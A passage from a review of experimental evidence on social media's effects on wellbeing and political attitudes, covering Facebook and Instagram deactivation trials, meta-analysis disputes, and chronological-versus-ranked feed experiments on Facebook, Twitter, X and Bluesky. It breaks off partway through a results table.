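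Server logs would record which feed each person had, how many posts they saw in each order and for how long. Researchers could first compare regions as assigned, then use the assignment as an instrument for exposure to the ranked feed. The exclusion restriction would be far easier to defend than for broadband, because the assignment would not affect a teenager's games, schoolwork or parents' jobs. But the estimate would still combine the effect of the order of the posts with the effect of the extra time a ranked feed leads people to spend.

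The last requirement is a link to health records, with users consenting before the feed changes so that their mood under the new feed doesn't affect who takes part. Serious outcomes are rare, so the study must be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD on a questionnaire, researchers who assign individuals at random need about 6,300 people in each group. If 1% of teenagers enter hospital for a mental health problem each year and ranking raises that to 1.1%, they need about 163,000 in each group to detect the increase, and more if they assign whole regions. Prescriptions and visits to a family doctor are more common than admissions, so a study that included them could be smaller.

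## Experiments that pay people to leave a platform

Researchers who cannot change a platform's feed can still pay people to stop looking at it. In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign some volunteers to leave a platform for a few weeks, then compare their mood with that of the volunteers who stayed. Like the college study, these trials estimate an access effect.

### From the invitation to the final survey

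The two largest trials, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, took place before the 2020 US presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports how participants' mood changed. Meta's researchers helped run the trials, but the academics on the team had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

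Meta showed an invitation at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users, all adults in the United States. People who clicked on it had to say how much they would want per week to deactivate their accounts for one week or for six. Only those willing to do so for $25 a week could continue. The main samples included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day.

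Researchers have to ask people how much they would need to be paid to leave Facebook before randomly assigning them, so that those who couldn't do without it are excluded from both groups. If researchers assigned people first and made the offer afterwards, those people would refuse it and drop out of the group that was supposed to leave. Similar people would remain in the comparison group, and the two groups would no longer match.

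After completing a first survey of mood, a randomly chosen 27% of participants learned that they would earn $150 for staying away for six weeks. The other 73% formed the control group and earned $25 for staying away for one week. Meta deactivated everyone's account on September 23 and restored the control group's accounts a week later. Participants could log back in at any time, but they lost the payment if they did. Messenger and WhatsApp remained available throughout.

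Meta could check compliance in its own records instead of relying on what people said. During the five weeks when only the deactivation group was paid to stay away, about 90% of the control group used the platform on any given day, compared with 15% to 20% of the deactivation group. The researchers adjusted for these lapses using the method described earlier for imperfect compliance, so their estimates are for someone who stays away completely. The effect of the offer itself was a little over a tenth smaller.

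In the two weeks after the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index.

Everyone in these trials used the platform and was willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers chose at random who would leave for longer, so self-selection cannot explain a difference between the groups. On Facebook, the deactivation group happened to start out in a worse mood than the control group. This would have hidden part of any benefit, so the researchers adjusted for each person's answers in the first survey.

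The trials also show how misleading surveys and cohort studies can be. Allcott and colleagues applied both methods to their trial participants, first comparing people with different levels of use and then following individuals over time. Both gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, sometimes with the wrong sign. This gives critics reason to distrust correlations, but not to assume that they always exaggerate harm.

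### What happened to people's mood

The first large trial, the 2018 one compared earlier with the college study, was smaller and simpler. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues published it as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They advertised the study to 1.9 million Facebook users, randomly assigned 2,897 people, and paid the treatment group to leave Facebook for four weeks. Leaving improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD, and people who felt worse at the start benefited more.

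The 2020 trials found smaller effects. The table gives the improvement in SD from staying away for six weeks instead of one.

| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | 0.028 (not significant) | 0.024 (not significant) |

The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD on Facebook and from about 0.01 to 0.07 SD on Instagram. These intervals rule out a large average effect of the kind the trials measured. On both platforms the improvement was greatest for happiness, whereas the public debate is mostly about depression and anxiety.

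The Instagram result is also uncertain because, unlike the Facebook result, it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers had planned to test 61 outcomes, most of them political, so about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if leaving a platform did nothing. Readers who were only ever interested in mood have less reason to apply the correction, and without it the Instagram result has a p-value of 0.016.

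Leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.060 SD, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to 3.8% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so the effect of leaving Facebook was a little over a fifth as large.

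The effects may be larger in some groups than on average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large and not significant. Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger people. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, however, and they tried several other ways of dividing the samples. The differences between the four Instagram groups also fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). The result for young women is more credible than one for an arbitrary subgroup, because they are the group critics of Instagram worry about most, but it needs a trial designed to test it.

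Two other comparisons fit the harm claim less well. Heavier users did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones, although they gave up more time on the platform. People who began in a worse mood also did not benefit significantly more than others, unlike in the 2018 trial.

### Where the time went

Participants who left Facebook or Instagram spent most or all of the freed time on other apps. Among the roughly one quarter who let the researchers track their apps, leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. Time on TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and web browsers rose by a few minutes each.

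The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of other apps, several of which also rank posts by predicted engagement. If 20 minutes of Instagram raise a user's symptoms by 0.5 points and 20 minutes of the replacements raise them by 0.3, the trial will show a benefit of 0.2 points. That figure is right for someone deciding whether to give up Instagram alone, but it underestimates the effect of all such apps on her.

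Leaving Instagram did not give people more time away from their phones, so the benefit probably did not come from extra sleep or more evenings with friends, unless the timing of their phone use changed. Something about Instagram seems to have been worse for them than the apps that replaced it. Political posts may have been the cause, since it was an election season, but the benefit was not significantly larger among politically active people.

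### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Dozens of smaller trials have asked people to leave social media or cut down. They typically last one to three weeks and recruit young adults, often college students, as Shores of Academia points out in *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*. Their results vary widely. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people stayed off social media for at least a week, with benefits ranging from 0.02 SD among 151 people to 0.47 SD among 140. The precision-weighted average was 0.11 SD.

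The meta-analysis *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* pooled ten trials with 1,491 participants (average age 24) and found that cutting down reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 SD after a correction for unpublished results (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). That is four times the Facebook estimate from 2020. Some of the difference may be real, because many small trials limit several platforms at once and use a full depression questionnaire. Trials that limited use showed twice the effect of trials that banned it, although this could be due to chance.

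The method of averaging matters too. If every trial estimated the same true effect, a trial with 17,800 participants would deserve about 110 times the weight of one with 150. Most meta-analyses assume instead that the true effect differs between trials, and they add the variance of those differences, τ², to each trial's own sampling variance:

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + τ²)

In the ten-trial analysis, the estimated variance in true effects between trials (τ²) was 0.026. The sampling variance is about 0.027 for a trial with 150 people and 0.0002 for the Facebook trial, so their weights would be about 19 and 38. The Facebook trial would therefore count only twice as much as a trial with less than a hundredth of its participants. This is reasonable if the small trials are sound and differ because they studied different situations, but if small trials tend to exaggerate effects, the average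 will be exaggerated too.

In early 2024 the psychologist Chris Ferguson published a meta-analysis of 27 studies, concluding that the effect of social media on mental health was indistinguishable from zero. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt responded with a series of posts, beginning with After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. They accused Ferguson of misreporting effect sizes and sample sizes and of choosing the wrong studies. In the second post, they counted five types of error, all of which pushed the average towards zero. In *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, Jané (2024) criticized the statistical approach of Rausch and Haidt's own re-analysis and, to a lesser extent, Ferguson's.

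Part of this dispute is about which trials should be averaged together. People who give up a habit may feel worse for the first few days, so a very short trial could measure withdrawal. Suppose that leaving social media raises symptoms by 0.10 SD after two days and lowers them by 0.20 SD after three weeks. Averaging equal numbers of two-day and three-week trials would show a benefit of 0.05 SD, which describes neither kind of trial and which few meta-analyses could distinguish from zero. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions are providing* (2025), which analyzed trials by length, supports separating them. It found a significant benefit of 0.156 SD and concluded that people need to cut down for at least a week to improve, with the best results perhaps at around three weeks.

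A larger meta-analysis suggests that the remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of the effect. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants, by the count in Yaraloop's *What Happens When You Actually Quit Social Media?*. They found that restriction significantly improved wellbeing, but they consider the effect small enough to give "only weak support" to restriction as a remedy. It is hard to defend the claim that leaving for a few weeks has an average effect of zero, but the true value for adults is probably nearer to the 0.04 to 0.09 SD of the large trials than to 0.25.

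### Expectations and Meta's unpublished study

People paid to leave Facebook know that they have left, whereas patients in a drug trial may not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Participants who have heard for years that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better and then report that they do. They may also want to give the answers the researchers seem to be looking for. Both effects would make leaving look more beneficial than it is.

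Many trials tell the control group to use social media as usual. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* argues that such a group may not account for people's expectations, because only the treatment group has done anything that might help. That study gave its control group an alternative activity instead. In the 2020 election trials, everyone, including the control group, joined a study about leaving a platform and left for at least a week. That reduces the problem, but participants who were still away in November knew it and could credit their abstinence for a good mood. They had also earned $125 more than the control group, which may have improved their mood a little.

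Making the control group leave for a week could have led the trial to understate the benefits of leaving. If the benefits of a week away last, the control group kept some of them, and the trial measured only what five more weeks added. The timing of the final survey could also have made the measured benefits smaller. Someone who answered on November 18 was describing the previous four weeks, but had been free to use the platform for two of them.

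A dispute over a study that Meta did not publish also centres on expectations. School districts suing Meta and other companies describe the study and quote internal documents in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. They planned to combine surveys by the research firm Nielsen with usage records from the platforms and people's phones. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

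Meta then halted the project. According to the districts, the company's stated reason was that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. Some employees disagreed. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to perception, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that hid their research on cigarettes. The districts also say that in December 2020 Meta told the US Senate it could not determine whether heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with depression or anxiety.

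Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was flawed. According to Fast Company, he implied that the company was disappointed by the study's failure to overcome expectation effects, not by its findings. On this view, people who think Facebook is bad for them feel better when they stop using it because they expect to, so their improvement isn't evidence of what the platform does to them.

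Stone is right that a one-week pilot without blinding can't separate the effect of leaving Facebook from the effect of believing it is harmful. But a link between that belief and feeling better without Facebook does not show that the belief caused the improvement, because people whom Facebook makes unhappy would also be the most likely to think badly of it. His objection applies equally to the 2020 election trials, which Meta helped to run and publish, and which had a better control group. The districts' account of the pilot comes from lawyers arguing a case and gives no sample size or effect size. The pilot therefore adds little to the published trials as evidence of harm, though how Meta handled it may matter a great deal in court.

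Participants' expectations could explain part of every estimate in this section, and perhaps most of any small estimate. They are a less obvious explanation for the results among young women on Instagram, because that trial ended in November 2020, almost a year before leaked company documents made Instagram's effects on teenage girls a major news story.

### Volunteers, short absences and lasting effects

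Fewer than 1% of the people invited to the 2020 trials completed them. The researchers weighted their samples to match other users on race, education, party and use of the platform, but they couldn't weight for traits they hadn't measured. People who will leave Facebook for $25 a week may already suspect it makes them unhappy, in which case the trials overstate the benefit of leaving for everyone else. The trials could also understate that benefit, because the people who accept the offer may care little about Facebook either way.

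About 10% of volunteers on Facebook and 13% on Instagram did not complete the final survey, and the deactivation group was about two percentage points more likely to finish. Allcott and colleagues calculated how far the results could shift if the extra people who finished were unusually happy or unhappy. Even in the worst case, the estimated effect on the index stayed above zero for Facebook, but not for Instagram.

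Even a six-week trial, which is long for this field, covers only a short part of a teenager's life. Benefits might grow as people rebuild other habits, or fade once the novelty wears off, so trials this short could underestimate or overestimate the long-run effect.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, adds that leaving a platform isn't the reverse of joining one. A 16-year-old who joined Instagram at 14, for example, may have learned to compare herself with everyone she sees. A trial compares two versions of her, both with two years of use, one of which then takes three weeks off. To learn what Instagram has done to her, we would need to compare her with a version who had never joined. If the habit of comparison persists during the break, trials of leaving will understate the effect of having joined, even if their estimates are accurate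 for the people who took part.

### When everyone leaves together

A participant who leaves Instagram usually does so alone, while her friends stay. Felton calls this a local intervention. A global intervention changes a whole community at once, as the original spread of social media did and as a ban would. If Y stands for one girl's symptom score, the two effects are:

effect of leaving alone = Y(she leaves, others stay) − Y(everyone stays)

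effect of everyone leaving = Y(everyone leaves) − Y(everyone stays)

They are equal only if her friends' use doesn't affect how she feels. Felton gives several reasons why it might. Friends can show her posts on their own phones. If social media makes them anxious, their anxiety may spread to her. Their plans and conversations may take place on an app she can no longer open, and they may have less time to see her in person. The news she reads may also be gloomier because gloomy stories spread well on social media.

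The following invented example has three sources of harm, measured in points on a symptom questionnaire.

| Situation | Her own use | Friends' use | Being left out | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Only she leaves | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Everyone leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deactivation trial would find a benefit of 0.1 points, although the platform causes 0.7 points of harm. If being left out made her feel 0.4 points worse instead of 0.2, quitting while others stayed would make her feel worse overall, and the trial would appear to show that the platform was good for her.

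People may stay on a platform because their friends are on it, even though all of them would be better off if everyone left. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found signs of this problem among US college students, in a 2023 study that Haidt and Rausch describe. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on their campus would leave too, the average price fell below zero, meaning that they would pay for it to happen. A majority said they would prefer a world without either platform, including more than half of active Instagram users.

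These prices show that the value of an account depends heavily on who else has one. They are less informative about mental health, since a student might want to get rid of Instagram because it wastes her time. But they do undermine a common objection to the claim of harm, which is that people would not keep using something that made them unhappy.

Spillovers probably make deactivation trials understate the harm of widespread use, but they could also make the trials overstate it. Someone who leaves alone can still hear about a party from friends who saw the invitation online, but if everyone left, the party might not happen. Lonely teenagers who rely on online friends could also lose more from everyone leaving than these trials suggest. A study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges, which affected whole campuses at once, estimated a somewhat larger effect of 0.085 SD, but the site had changed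 too much by 2020 for the difference to measure spillovers.

### Trials with teenagers

The large trials excluded anyone under 18, and the average participant in Burnell and colleagues' meta-analysis was 23. Evidence from distressed young people is encouraging but limited. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 220 of them that found all three decreases.

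*Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes the British government's test of three restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and removing the apps altogether. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, families found the curfew easiest to keep to, and it brought the most consistent reports of better sleep. The pilots relied on self-reports from a small number of teenagers, and the government warns that they can't establish causal effects, though EMARKETER presents the findings as evidence of measurable health benefits. The pilots are more useful for finding out which restrictions families will tolerate.

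The IRL trial in Bradford, in the north of England, should be far more informative. Born in Bradford's *From observation to intervention* describes the plan to randomly assign whole school year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15. Some year groups will carry on as normal, while in the others an app will limit social media to one hour in total between 7am and 9pm. The researchers will measure symptoms of anxiety. They announced this design before the trial began, and there are no results yet.

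Most pupils' classmates will face the same limit, so the trial can capture some of the spillovers that individual trials miss, but not all, because friends in other years and at other schools will still be online as usual. As in any trial of this kind, pupils in the restricted groups will also know what the researchers hope to find.

Assigning whole year groups makes a trial less precise, as assigning whole regions does. If a year group has 200 pupils and 1% of the variation in anxiety is between year groups, the trial needs about three times as many pupils as one that assigns individuals (1 + 199 × 0.01). Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD with 80% probability would take about 9,400 pupils in 47 year groups, or fewer if the researchers adjust for earlier anxiety. A smaller trial could easily miss an effect of the size found among adults.

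Most evidence of this kind also comes from the United States and Western Europe. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for a reduction trial in many countries, following pilots with 894 people in three of them. Neither that trial nor the one in Bradford will change how the platforms order posts, so a pupil with an hour a day on TikTok will still see the same engagement-ranked feed.

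## Experiments that switch the ranking algorithm

To test whether engagement ranking causes harm, researchers can randomly assign users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Everyone keeps their account, friends and messages, so this design tests critics' claim about ranking more directly than any other. Mandile's study of Instagram's 2016 switch to a ranked feed could not separate the effect of ranking from that of Stories, which launched the same summer. In a randomized trial, a new feature reaches both groups, so its effect largely cancels out when they are compared.

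Participants' expectations are also less of a problem than in deactivation trials. Someone who gives up Instagram for a month may expect to feel better, but few people have strong beliefs about what a chronological feed will do to their mood.

These trials measure the whole effect of replacing one feed with another, including any change in how long people scroll, so their results don't predict what would happen if a company kept the same ranking but limited scrolling time.

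### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The best-known trial of this kind ran during the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. It was part of the same partnership between Meta and outside academics as the 2020 deactivation trials. From September 24 to December 23, a random group of consenting adults saw chronological feeds on Facebook or Instagram, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

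People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the two platforms and moved some of that time to other apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that use of TikTok rose by 36% (about two hours over the whole trial) and use of YouTube by 20% (about five and a half hours).

The chronological feed also changed which posts users saw. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Political content increased on both platforms. The share of content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side of politics fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. More of the feed came from moderate or politically mixed sources.

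The researchers found that these changes had no significant effect on how far apart people stood on the issues, how much they disliked the other party's supporters (affective polarization) or how much they knew about politics. Another trial in the partnership, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

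Three months may be too short to change attitudes people have held for years. The chronological group also kept seeing posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked. Milli and colleagues add that ranking rewards people for writing certain kinds of posts, and that a trial on a small share of users cannot remove that incentive.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a wider switch to chronological feeds. When every user was switched, retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the runs. Retweets are a poor measure of mood, so it is still unknown how such a switch would affect the way people feel.

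### Emergency measures and Meta's role

For more than half of the trial, the control group did not have Facebook's usual ranking. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticize Guess and his colleagues for not reporting these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after November 3.

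Guess and his co-authors found that untrustworthy content made up a 41% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. The emergency period covered about 56% of the trial, so a 24% drop during it would have lowered the ranked feed's average by about 13%. Without that drop, the gap would have been about 32%. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

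The criticism means that the trial partly compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained version of Facebook's ranking, and may have missed effects of the ordinary version. It does not show that the result on attitudes was wrong. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it, since platforms don't register such changes in advance.

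A second dispute is about Meta's influence on the research. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the outside researchers as fully independent and unpaid by the company. As in the deactivation trials, the academics had the final say over the analysis and text. But another paper from the partnership, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, explains that Meta and the research organization NORC collected the data, and that Meta wrote the code that prepared the platform's records for analysis.

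Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", a phrase he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. This could have shaped the public's first impression of the project, but it would not have made any of the estimates wrong.

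### How Twitter users rated posts from both feeds

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023, they recruited 806 adults and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, shuffled together. Because the same person rated both, differences between happy and unhappy users cannot explain the results.

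| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

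Ranked tweets made readers feel more of all four emotions. The researchers had expected them to make readers happier and less angry, since a platform has reason to keep an algorithm that brings people back. Anger stood out among political tweets, where the ranked feed raised the anger tweet authors expressed by 0.75 SD and the anger readers felt by 0.37 SD.

The last two rows of the table are relevant to the defence that ranking gives people what they want. Twitter had found in internal tests that the ranked feed kept users on the platform longer, but these users only slightly preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. However, people may give more high-minded answers in a survey than their behaviour suggests.

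Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, and readers felt happier. However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, so few of them may have been civil posts from political opponents.

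These results describe reactions to single tweets. The study did not measure general well-being, and a 0.12 SD rise in anxiety after reading a tweet is not comparable with a 0.12 SD rise on an anxiety questionnaire about the past month. The reactions could add up over years of scrolling or fade within minutes.

### X with ranking switched on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranked "For you" tab with its chronological "Following" tab. Because X let users choose between the two, the researchers could run the trial without the company. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users a few dollars to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

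Before the trial, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one for each starting feed. In each, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (SD) | Ranking switched off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
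| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were significant. In the raw data, 25.2% of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

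Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. People who switched to the ranked feed also began following more conservative activists. After the trial, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Those who turned ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

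### Why the direction of the switch matters

If ranking changes whom people follow, turning it off removes only part of its influence. A simple version of the argument is:

effect of switching on = effect of the ranked feed itself + effect of the accounts it leads people to follow

effect of switching off = −(effect of the ranked feed itself)

Suppose the ranked feed raises a user's hostility by 0.2 points directly, and the accounts she discovers through it add another 0.3. Switching ranking on would raise her hostility by 0.5 points, but switching it off later would lower it by only 0.2, because she would still follow those accounts. A trial that only switches ranking off would miss three fifths of the effect.

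This is a serious problem for the Meta trial, which replaced ranked feeds that people were already using. The trial measured what happened when those users lost the ranking, so it is weaker evidence about what years of ranking had already done to them. Felton made a similar point about deactivation, that leaving a platform isn't the reverse of joining it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow may also explain why leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in 2018 but switching off its ranking in 2020 did not, since people who leave also stop seeing those accounts.

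The asymmetry on X is unlikely to be due to chance. If turning ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined attitude index would have moved by −0.12 SD. It moved by +0.02 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. For engagement, the two effects may well be equal in size.

Self-selection is harder to rule out as an explanation for the asymmetry. Users were randomized within each experiment, but they had chosen their starting feed themselves, so the comparison between the two experiments is not randomized. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and heavier users of X. The asymmetry remained after the groups were reweighted to match on such traits, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Randomly assigning new accounts to a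 feed from their first day would avoid this problem.

### Three purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

X can change its algorithm during a trial without telling anyone. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, avoided this problem by building their own feeds on Bluesky, an open-source platform that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. They assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The instructions told participants they might or might not notice a difference, which should have limited the effect of expectations.

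One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts by predicted engagement, favoring popular posts similar to those the user had liked. The third, called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement, but it moved constructive political posts up and moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from someone who posted more than five times in a day.

Such an adjustment can be small. A pilot version multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by 0.965 if the post was purely toxic and by 1.02 if it was purely constructive. A toxic post with 1,000 likes therefore ranked like an ordinary post with about 785, and a constructive one like a post with about 1,150. This reduced the toxic share of the pilot's top 250 posts from 4.3% to 2.8%, a difference of only about four posts.

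Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* reports that, in the full trial, engagement ranking raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Engagement ranking also made users worse at judging social norms about politics. The college study similarly found that students overestimated their classmates' drinking after Facebook arrived.

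The trial, which no company controlled, is strong evidence that engagement ranking can amplify outrage. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect on X or Facebook, whose algorithms are more complex. Brady and colleagues also required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the trial could not fully capture any harm ranking causes by keeping people online longer.

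Participants rated their experience of Bluesky about as highly with the less extreme feeds, and in some respects higher. This suggests that a platform could reduce outrage without annoying its users. The surveys included no scale of general well-being, however, and people can enjoy an app that makes them anxious.

### Well-being and younger users

The Meta trial tested hypotheses about polarization, political knowledge and participation, and its main results don't cover mental health. Of the four studies, only the one on X tested whether extended use of a different feed changed general well-being, using an index based on questions about topics such as life satisfaction. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect from switching ranking on or off. Low well-being rose by 0.033 SD after switching it on and by 0.010 SD after switching it off.

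Of these two null results, the one for switching ranking off is more informative. The 95% confidence interval for switching ranking on, calculated from the reported p-values, runs from about −0.03 to 0.10 SD, so harm as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook (0.060 SD in the 2020 trial) is possible. The interval for switching it off, calculated the same way, runs from about −0.03 to 0.05 SD. Assigning these users to a chronological feed therefore probably did not improve their well-being by more than about 0.03 SD over seven weeks.

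Given the political results, critics of ranking could reasonably argue that experiments that switch it off miss lasting damage. But switching ranking on did not clearly worsen well-being either. This trial had 1,206 people who started on a chronological feed, and a trial with equally precise measures would need about 4,600 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD.

Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on well-being. The company's researchers concluded that general sentiment surveys were probably unreliable for measuring this and proposed asking people about specific experiences instead. Those questions may well be more sensitive, as Milli and colleagues' results for single tweets suggest. But the null result may also mean that the average effect on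 well-being is small, and changing the question afterwards doesn't rule that out.

None of these four studies reports results for minors, who are at the centre of the debate, or for depression, anxiety disorders, eating disorders or self-harm. The Meta and Twitter studies admitted only adults, the participants on X were about 50 on average, and Brady and colleagues recruited partisans and asked how they would vote. None of the studies tested TikTok, Snapchat or YouTube, and only the Meta trial included Instagram. They show that ranking can change what adults read, how angry it makes them and sometimes what they believe, but they leave open whether ranking causes depression in minors.

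## Experiments that re-rank or filter posts

A chronological feed is one alternative to engagement ranking. To test others, researchers have built their own rankings and filters and run them in users' browsers. This lets them test narrower claims, such as the hypothesis that hostile posts cause most of the harm.

### Changing a feed from inside the browser

A browser extension is a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it. Stray and colleagues built one that collects the first posts the platform sends, usually about 50, when a participant opens Facebook, Reddit or X. It forwards their text to the researchers' server, where software scores the posts, then reorders them, deletes some or adds new ones. The browser displays the result as if it had come from the platform.

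The control group's posts also went through the server, which returned them unchanged. The server waited half a second before returning each feed, so slower loading could not explain a difference between the groups.

The extension changes only what the participant sees in her own browser, and she has agreed to it, so researchers don't need the company's permission. The company has no say in which feeds they test or what they publish. But an extension doesn't work in phone apps, and it can rearrange only what the platform sends. Unless the researchers add posts from elsewhere, engagement ranking still determines which posts participants can see. Software problems can also delay a study. Three of Stray and colleagues' five rankings did not start on Facebook until October 21, 2024, two weeks before the election they were meant to cover.

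### Moving hostile political posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. A large language model checked each political post on X for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

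The study consisted of two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024, which 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, and the changes to the feeds lasted a week.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
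|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
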